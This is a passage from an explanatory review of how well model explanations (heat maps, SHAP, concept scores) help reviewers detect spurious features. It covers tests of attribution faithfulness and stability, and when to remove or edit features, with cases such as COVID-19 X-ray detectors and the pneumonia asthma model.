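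González and colleagues attribute the difference to belief bias, the tendency of people to judge something by whether it fits their existing beliefs. People can reject a model that plainly violates their expectations, but they have more trouble when both models roughly meet those expectations. Even then they can sometimes succeed if the attribution method suits them, as the 85% shows.

### Planted faults

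Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models to estimate the stage of bone growth from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. They added a spurious feature (a small hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to the training images for one class, such as hands of children before puberty. The model could then use that feature as a shortcut to identify the class.

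They checked that each model had really learned the shortcut by calculating a *spurious score*. They took images without the tag that the model had put in some other class, added the tag and counted how many predictions switched:

spurious score = P(predicts the tag's class with the tag | predicted another class without it)

Suppose a model puts 200 untagged X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes on the tag. The score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three planted features. This test doesn't need an explanation of the model, but the tester has to know what to paste.

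With flawed and sound models to compare, they could measure three properties of a heat map method.

| Measure | Which maps it compares | A useful method gives |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The flawed model's map of a tagged image and an ideal map showing only the tag | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | The flawed and sound models' maps of an untagged image | Low similarity |
| False alarm | The flawed and sound models' maps of a tagged image | Low similarity |

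They scored the similarity of two maps on a scale where unrelated images get nearly 0 and identical ones get 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

On hand X-rays, known signal detection for the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods, so the maps showed the tag when it was there. For the blurred background it was only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps hardly showed the blur, even though the flawed model depended on it just as it had on the tag.

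The results for untagged images are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for cause for concern, and the other scored 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert a reviewer who didn't know about the tag. By their own rule of thumb, though, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the flawed model's maps did look different from the sound model's. But a real reviewer has no sound model to compare with, and a map that the fault has changed quite a lot can still look normal on its own.

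The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged images to sound models, the maps often highlighted the tag, even though adding it rarely changed those models' predictions. The maps' similarity to the ideal tag-only map was 0.46 to 0.61 for hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. A reviewer worried about tags might retrain a sound model because of such a map.

### Did people reject the flawed model?

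Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to review the dog models. About half had trained a model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw heat maps, influential training examples or concept scores. Concept scores cover only the concepts that someone chooses to test, such as having a tag. That person collects images that share the concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates them from other images. The score measures how sensitive the model's output for a class is to movement in that direction.

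These were the median ratings:

| Shown alongside predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people rated the flawed model 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any kind of explanation. The explanations made them less confident, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rated it 2. The warning alone did not help, since people who had it but saw no explanations still rated the model 4.

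A hospital that uses a model only after a clear yes would have held this one back at a rating of 3, but a company that goes ahead unless somebody objects would have released it. A lower rating doesn't always mean that people have found the fault. Those who saw influential training examples also gave the sound model a 3, so they seem to have become warier of models in general. People who saw heat maps or concept scores did rate the two models a point apart, even without a warning. However, medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a one-point gap could reflect a large or small shift in opinion.

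### Could software see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about a fault than people can see. They replaced the human reviewer with a classifier that learned to tell explanations of flawed models from explanations of sound ones. For each kind of planted feature (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 flawed and 70 sound models, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on that test, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

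The reasoning behind the score comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from flawed models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can achieve, measured in bits, is

1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if flawed and sound models produce explanations with the same distribution, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of D because their classifiers weren't good enough to estimate D reliably.

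On flat shapes, heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the planted feature, and influential training examples did better, at 0.80 to 0.89. On pictures of three-dimensional scenes, heat maps scored at least 0.98, even on images that didn't contain the planted feature and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing odd in the map. Planting a fault seems to have changed how the models processed all images, including those where the fault played no part.

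This shows that the explanations contained some information about the fault, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reveal an *unknown* fault. The classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the fault it then had to find. A reviewer has one model and no labelled collection of flawed ones. A team that suspected a square strongly enough to train all those models could just paste it onto some images and calculate the spurious score. A better test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on stripes and see whether it could then recognise models that rely on squares.

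### Professionals who trust the plots too much

The flaws in the dog models may have been too hard for people with little training to spot. But Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) report in *Interpreting Interpretability* that professional data scientists also miss plainly visible flaws. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether someone had a high income. Six had an additive model with curves they could read directly, and five had SHAP plots of a more complicated model.

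Kaur and colleagues had tampered with the data in ways that imitate common mistakes. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless developer might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions therefore spiked at 38. The researchers asked each of the 11 participants how age was related to income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Only four noticed it. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that the data included education twice in different forms, and one noticed that three categories of worker were really the same category under different names. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

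The additive model's curves show exactly how it makes predictions, so unfaithful explanations can't be the whole problem. People saw evidence of a fault in the model and mistook it for a fact about the world.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For 97 of these people, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of everyone surveyed rated it favourably for deployment. Hardly anyone could accurately say what the score on the plots measured (5.6% for plots of single predictions and 1.9% for plots of the whole model), which may explain why nonsensical plots had so little effect on willingness to deploy the model.

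People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. Those who had more experience or read the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that teaching reviewers to read the plots might be worth the time.

Adding more information to an explanation can make a bad model harder to recognise. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time. The researchers asked 83 crowd workers to judge eight candidates each with the model's help. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy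 statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed which features the model used.

The people with the most charts agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In that least informed group, 12 of 28 people raised a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule. Judging by the bail study, a feature attribution with race and gender at the top would probably have warned them. The result is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a long review document that omits what the model relies on, but not really evidence against attributions.

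People can't reliably tell whether an explanation has helped them. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them useful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw no highlights. In another experiment, professional fraud analysts judged real transactions no better with LIME or SHAP than with the model's score alone. Both experiments tested single decisions, but overconfidence could do at least as much harm in a review of the model.

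The order in which reviewers see good and bad cases seems to matter less. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports that order had at best a limited effect in experiments where people corrected a model through its explanations. People who saw many of the model's failures early may have relied on it less afterwards, apparently without realising it.

### Why the results differ

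These studies disagree in large part because they differed in whether people could see the model's flaw in the explanation, had a reason to suspect it, and looked at cases where it was present.

Snow and hospital tags show up on a heat map, but a blurred background or the shape of a fox's ear barely does. More careful reviewing won't make up for this, although a different kind of explanation might. Reviewers can also miss a problem that is visible, as most of the data scientists did when they looked at the spike at age 38 and saw nothing wrong.

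Suspicion helped in the dog study, but nobody told the crowd workers in the newsgroup test to look out for message headers. They may not have needed telling, because they saw a list of words, and "posting" looks out of place among reasons for calling a text atheist, even to someone who has never thought about headers. Someone viewing a heat map has to work out what the bright patch is and why it might matter, and a concept score requires someone to think of the concept beforehand.

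Software can suggest some of the shortcuts to check for. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats those as candidate concepts. It separated the hospital tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. A newer approach uses language models to describe what the explanations highlight. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extracted the stretches of sound that best explained a model's decisions, had several audio-language models describe them, and used another language model to find recurring themes. This reliably revealed shortcuts the models had learned, such as using laughter to detect applause. A person still has to decide whether laughter is a fair clue, but they no longer have to think of it first. However,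 the audio equivalent of a slight blur might be harder to describe than laughter.

Then there is the question of which cases the reviewer sees. "Posting" was in 22% of the training posts, so someone who reads six posts at random has a good chance of meeting it at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.22)⁶ ≈ 77%

If it had been in only 2% of posts, the chance would have been 11%. A reviewer who suspects a feature can avoid this problem by choosing cases that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this, and add that the explanation should be for the class that the feature is supposed to predict. A reviewer who suspects no particular feature can at least take cases from every hospital, scanner or branch that supplied data, because spurious features often come from differences between sources.

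All this affects how reassuring it should be when a review finds nothing. Suppose that 10% of models like this one have a serious fault, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. If the likely faults are visible and the reviewers know what to look for, they might catch 80% of them. The probability that a model is faulty after they have passed it is then

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

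If the likely faults are ones that nobody has thought of, the reviewers might catch only 20% of them, and the probability after a clean review is still about 8%. With these made-up numbers and the earlier threshold of just under 5%, the first model is ready to use, but the second needs more investigation even though its explanations look fine.

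## When an explanation looks wrong, is the model at fault?

An explanation can look wrong for four reasons. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its prediction. It may be faithful but specific to one training run, so that retraining with the same code and data would give a different explanation. The model may rely on a spurious feature, or the reviewer's expectation may be mistaken. Only reliance on a spurious feature is clearly a reason to change the model.

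This table shows what to expect from five tests if only one of the causes is at work.

| Test | Unfaithful explanation | Accident of one run | Spurious feature | Mistaken expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the feature and watch the prediction | Hardly moves | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Randomise the model's weights | Explanation may stay the same | Explanation changes | Explanation changes | Explanation changes |
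| Retrain with other random seeds | No clear pattern | Feature gains or loses importance | Feature usually stays important | Feature usually stays important |
| Test on external data | Model does well | Model does well | Model often does badly | Model does well |
| Ask where the data came from | Nothing suspicious | Nothing suspicious | A reason why feature and answer went together in this data only | Nothing suspicious |

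A single row is rarely enough to show whether the model is at fault. A prediction can stay the same when a feature changes because a proxy feature supplies the same information, and a model that relies on a spurious feature can still pass an external test.

### Check more cases first

Before running any of these tests, the reviewer should check whether the oddity recurs. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score near zero, as one would hope. They generalized these scores into two rules and checked them on other sentences. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 held only 3.1% of the time. The rule that common words like "for" score between −0.05 and 0.05 held 64% of the time.

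More than a third of those common words had a noticeable score, although the model was right on 97.6% of positive sentences. It is therefore ordinary for "for" to be highlighted in one sentence, and this gives a reviewer little reason to object. It is better to write the suspicion down as a rule and count how often the rule holds.

### The explanation may misdescribe the model

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives a clear case of an unfaithful explanation, from a model that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans. The model used the lungs to predict certain lung abnormalities, but Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted the heart and the body wall, so a reviewer would have concluded that the model was using the wrong organ.

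The fault lies in an averaging step. Inside an image model are grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. The gradient at a place is how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if the pattern were stronger there. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid before multiplying it by the pattern's strength, and HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, doesn't. With invented numbers for one feature map and two places, the average gradient is 1 and the results are:

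| Place | Pattern strength | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Heart | 4 | −1 | 4 | −4 |

Grad-CAM highlights the heart most brightly, although the heart lowered the score. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) suggests that something similar happened because the lung abnormalities are light grey and the heart is lighter than the lung tissue beside it.

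If the feature maps feed directly into a single final layer, the HiResCAM values add up to the model's score, apart from a constant, so the map provably shows which grid positions contributed to the score. Many common image models average each feature map before the final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position in a feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. The right level of suspicion toward an odd Grad-CAM map therefore depends on the model's design.

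Inspecting the map more closely won't reveal this kind of error. Draelos and Carin point out that if a model recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks, so poor overlap with the train isn't evidence that the map is wrong. When they showed crowd workers faithful maps and less faithful Grad-CAM maps, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be more focused on the object for most kinds of object.

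### Randomise the weights, or change the feature

One quick test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the model learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on it. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, while those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change.

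With a third method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to zero almost immediately. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the drop.

A second check used models trained on shuffled labels. These models memorised over 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so the explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer.

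Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement for an explanation method, since Grad-CAM passed them and still highlighted the heart. Failing them isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this.

Changing the feature tests more directly whether the model relies on it. It can also expose false alarms, such as maps that highlight a planted tag the model ignores. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers on X-rays and also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture. The second change raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, so the model was using how patients were positioned.

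However, an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. The model's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on similarly altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar pictures rather than from lost information. A reviewer who changes a suspicious feature should therefore also make an equally large change elsewhere for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches.

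### The remove-and-retrain test

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test of attribution methods, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel in the training and test images with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for instance the top 50% in each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
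4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels at random.

A good explanation method should find the informative pixels, so removing the pixels it picks should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. Across three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

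The test has serious weaknesses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that it measures a new model, not the one that produced the attributions. If several features carry the same information, the new model's accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, even if the original model used only one.

The shape of the removed area can also give the answer away. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a model that has to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The new model can then answer perfectly by looking for the blank, so the good method gets a bad mark. They break down the information about the class C that remains in the altered image x′, where M is the mask of removed pixels:

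I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third cancels some of the second, but falls to zero if the new model can recover the mask from the altered image, which is easy when the removed pixels are replaced with a flat colour. ROAD, a version of the test, fills the gaps in a way that hides the mask. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

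*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, November 2025) identified another problem, which comes from negative scores. Suppose that wheels count for "lorry" and against "car". Removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the wheels from pictures of lorries but leaves them in pictures of cars. A new model trained on the altered pictures learns that visible wheels indicate a car, so its accuracy stays high. The attribution method therefore gets a poor rating, even though it described the original model correctly.

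Cai and colleagues propose several revisions. One ranks pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Another keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so a good method preserves accuracy. The fastest revision also keeps those pixels but retrains only the original model's final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. This makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it stays much closer to the model under review.

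Cai and colleagues tried three methods on small datasets, and under the original test all three did worse than random, as in 2018. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients consistently came first. They see this as evidence for the revisions, because theory favours integrated gradients. That reasoning is partly circular, because the test is meant to find out whether the theoretically favoured method works. On one large model of a newer design, integrated gradients did no better than random even under the revised tests. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that it barely distinguished between methods.

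Researchers haven't settled on one version of the test. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also replaces full retraining with a shorter round of further training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls the original one of the more defensible tests, though computationally demanding, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to argue for a new method. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes an equivalent test for explanations that name influential training examples, which involves removing those examples, retraining the model and measuring how much its error on the explained case changes.

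These tests mainly help a reviewer choose an attribution method before the review begins. They can't establish whether a particular model relies on a particular tag, which the reviewer can check much more easily by pasting the tag onto some images.

### Another training run might give a different explanation

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples. A random seed fixes these choices, and two seeds can produce equally accurate models with different explanations.

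Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 models on the same breast cancer data with different seeds. Two of the features, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance differed between the two models in 48% of model pairs. A reviewer who expected area to outrank perimeter would therefore have objected to a large share of the models for no good reason. The researchers used different test cases for each seed, which exaggerated the instability across the dataset. With fixed test cases, the share of unstable feature pairs dropped from 37% to 23%. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

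Better attribution methods can't remove this instability. If two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model must either change between them or leave the two features tied.

To check whether an order is stable, Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and calculating

Z = mean difference / (s / √M)

where the differences are between the two features' importance in each model, s is their standard deviation and M is the number of models. Suppose income minus debt comes to 0.04, −0.03, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.01 in five invented credit models. The mean is 0.012, s is 0.038 and Z is about 0.7. This is well below their threshold of 1.96, so the reviewer shouldn't read anything into which feature comes first. (With only five models, a standard t-test would set the threshold higher, at 2.78.)

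Explanations of image models also vary when the models are retrained. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained neural networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only things like the seed or the order of the data. They then trained a classifier to tell which of two models an explanation came from. They defined consistency as 100% if the classifier could only guess and 0% if it was always right. The average was about 33%, so the classifier was right roughly 83% of the time. But it may have picked up differences too small to matter to a reviewer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that measures of shortcut use stayed fairly stable across seeds when they compared whole regions over many images.

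Varying one thing at a time helps distinguish an accident of training from an unfaithful method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares several attribution methods on the same text model, then the same method on ten models trained with different seeds. The methods gave different attributions even on a single model, so at least some of them added a bias of their own. Such disagreement is common, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that practitioners have no principled way to resolve it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that attributions can also differ between types of model, even when their predictions are equivalent.

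Some tools for explaining language models are themselves trained, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of those parts recur when researchers retrain the tool with another random seed, so a reviewer who sees an odd part should retrain the tool before considering retraining the model.

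A model can be at fault even when the problem comes only from its random seed. Perimeter and area may swap places in the feature ranking when a model is retrained with a new seed, which is harmless because they measure nearly the same thing. But if one of five models trained with different seeds relies on a hospital tag, that model is unsound, even though the other four don't use the tag. Averaging the explanations of all five would hide this, and the reviewer has to judge the model that will go into use.

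### The feature may be spurious

When DeGrave and colleagues examined COVID-19 detectors, the heat maps, the swapped markers and the X-rays from other hospitals were all evidence of a real fault. The poor performance at other hospitals might not have been the model's fault, though. The journal figures in the training data probably show striking cases, whereas the other hospitals had counted anyone with a positive laboratory test, including people whose lungs looked normal. A model that had correctly learned the signs of COVID-19 would miss those people. The researchers then counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, but performance was still much worse than on the original data. Simpler models didn't close the gap either.

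Asking where the data came from would have raised the suspicion before anyone drew a heat map. Some of the 408 positive X-rays had arrows drawn on them for readers, while all 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Data from the same place can still differ in other ways that need checking. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positive and negative X-rays from one region of Spain, but the two sets came from different periods and a different range of hospitals, and those models did badly elsewhere too.

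### The expectation may be mistaken

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a case where a surprising signal proved real. Wulczyn and colleagues trained a model on microscope slides to predict survival, then grouped small patches of the slides by appearance to see which kinds the model associated with the highest risk. The highest-risk patches showed tumour next to fat. A reviewer might well have taken this for an accident of how the tissue was cut, since fat isn't an obvious thing for a cancer model to rely on.

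Pathologists had independently noticed much the same thing without a model. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* defines this pattern in colorectal cancer as at least five tumour cells directly touching fat cells. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two discoveries and says the role of tumour and fat in predicting survival had been underappreciated. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that a separate model, trained to predict spread to the lymph nodes, also picked out fat, this time with inflammation.

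The strongest evidence comes from measuring the feature without the model. Pathologists learned to recognise it on slides, and *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, found that contact between tumour and fat predicts worse outcomes. All the studies it covered were retrospective, and differences in treatment might explain some of the link. It is also unclear whether fat helps the tumour to grow or is just a sign that the tumour is spreading irregularly. Predicting survival doesn't require knowing which is true, but using the model to choose treatments might, and the asthma pattern presents the same difficulty.

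Tests on the model alone could not have shown that this signal was real. Altering the fat would have changed the predictions whether or not the link was spurious, and models trained with other seeds might have learned the same pattern. To tell whether a feature is spurious or their own expectation is mistaken, reviewers need evidence from outside the model and its training data.

### How much an objection should count

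Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reviews 1,000 models and 20% are flawed. Reviewers object to 60% of the flawed models and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers object | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Reviewers pass the model | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |

Reviewers are twice as likely to object to a flawed model as to a sound one. An objection therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to only 33%, so two out of three objections are to sound models. A pass lowers the chance only to 12.5%.

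What to do next depends on how bad each mistake would be. By the earlier rule, a 33% chance of a flaw justifies changing the model if approving a flawed model is more than twice as bad as changing a sound one. At 12.5%, it must be more than seven times as bad. The review therefore affects the decision only if approving a flawed model is between two and seven times as bad. Below that range, an objection isn't enough to justify retraining. Above it, even a model that passed is too risky to approve without further evidence.

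A follow-up test can help a lot. Suppose it flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes. Among the 360 models that reviewers objected to, it flags 108 flawed and 24 sound ones, so a flagged model has an 82% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% for an unflagged one. If keeping a flawed model costs as much as retraining a sound one, testing all 360 models and acting on the results is worthwhile as long as each test costs less than about 23% of one such error.

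### When to retrain at once

An objection justifies retraining at once if reviewers would hardly ever raise it against a sound model. If reviewers had objected to only 5% of the sound models in the example, an objection would have meant a 75% chance of a flaw. An additive model's curve that rises with a leaked patient ID justifies retraining at once, because the curve is certainly faithful and no external result could make the ID legitimate. So does a legally prohibited feature, once a faithful explanation or a direct test shows that the model uses it. Retraining at once can also make sense on weaker evidence if it costs little and a flawed model would do great harm, but only if the reviewer knows what to change. Training again on the same confounded X-rays would probably produce the same fault.

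Most other objections justify only further testing, with the model kept out of use in the meantime. These include a single odd case, a heat map from a method that fails the sanity checks, a change of order between correlated features, and a surprising result that experts aren't confident about. The easiest tests should come first: looking at more cases, asking where the data came from, and changing the feature with a suitable control. If the prediction doesn't move and no proxy feature could be responsible, the reviewer should doubt the explanation before the model. If it does move, testing the model on external data where the feature and the answer no longer go together can show whether it has learned a false pattern or a real one the reviewer didn't know about.

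## When should a problematic feature be removed?

Once reviewers are convinced that a feature is spurious, the obvious remedy is to delete it and retrain the model. This sometimes works very well, depending largely on how well the remaining features can replace the deleted one.

### Crowd workers improve a model by deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues tried removing words from the newsgroup model that recognised atheist posts partly by words from message headers. They recruited crowd workers with no experience of choosing features. Each worker saw ten posts, with ten influential words in each, and marked the words that the next model shouldn't use. The researchers began with ten workers and trained a new model for each, leaving out the words that worker had marked. They then showed each new model to five more workers, producing 50 models, and repeated this step to produce 250.

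A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final model took just under 11 minutes of people's time. Accuracy rose on the external web pages, where the original model had done little better than chance. The workers didn't know those pages existed, so they can't have tailored their choices to them.

The workers also largely agreed with each other. When software picked posts that covered the most influential words, they removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these, and all of them chose 68. When the posts were picked at random, they removed only 157 words, and the models improved less.

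Deletion suited this task because the unwanted words were easy to spot and the posts contain plenty of religious vocabulary for the model to use instead. Repeating the deletion and retraining probably mattered too. Once the header words are gone, the model can switch to the names of frequent posters, and people would only discover this by looking at an explanation of the retrained model.

*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes a similar routine for a model that directs police patrols. Developers compare how much each feature contributes to the predictions with how strongly it correlates with race. They remove the features above a threshold, retrain the model and repeat the comparison. They also remove features that contribute little but correlate strongly with race, because these could become influential once other features are removed. The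 researchers worried that this cycle might never end, but no feature was above the threshold after the third training run. The method needs a model that starts with many redundant features. It also checks features one at a time, so it could miss several that each correlate weakly with race but together reveal it.

Weak features can be worth removing for purely statistical reasons. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) reports that the usual training method gives some weak features too much weight, which makes a model predict one class more often than it should. Removing those features reduced this bias without harming accuracy, in both simple models and deep networks.

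### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

The pneumonia model with the odd asthma pattern is a harder case, because the pattern was real. In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Rich Caruana trained the most accurate model, a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

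In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Caruana recalled that a friend was training a different system on the same data, one that produced readable rules. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they could explain the rule. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they notice symptoms early, and they often already have a doctor. Hospitals also tended to send them straight to intensive care. They got such good treatment that their death rate was almost half that of other patients.

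The link between asthma and survival was reliable as long as nobody acted on the model's predictions. If a hospital used them to send asthmatics home, those patients would lose the prompt treatment that had produced the link. Testing the model on data from other hospitals would probably not have exposed the problem, since those hospitals presumably treated asthmatics promptly too.

Nobody could interpret the neural network, but it was trained on the same records and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists three ways the team could have repaired it: retraining it without the asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or recording every asthmatic patient as having died, to reflect the intensive care they had needed. The third would have treated receiving intensive care as if it were death.

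The team rejected the network even though it could probably have fixed the asthma problem. It worried that the network had learned similar patterns that the rules hadn't revealed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

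### How an additive model lets experts repair it

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same study, with 46 features each. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and the 0.843 of logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with some that the 1990s project had missed, as its researchers had feared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana (2017) added heart disease to the list in a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

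Experts can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term. The model then predicts asthmatics' risk from their other features alone. Deleting the term doesn't raise or lower predictions overall, because training shifts each term's curve to average zero over the training patients.

Doctors who believe that asthma raises the risk of death can change the model's asthma term so that it adds to the risk score. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The number of points to add has to come from medical knowledge or other data, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without prompt care.

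### An editing session with a physician

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician and three researchers edited the pneumonia model. Their editing tool displays each curve, lets people reshape it and immediately recalculates the model's accuracy.

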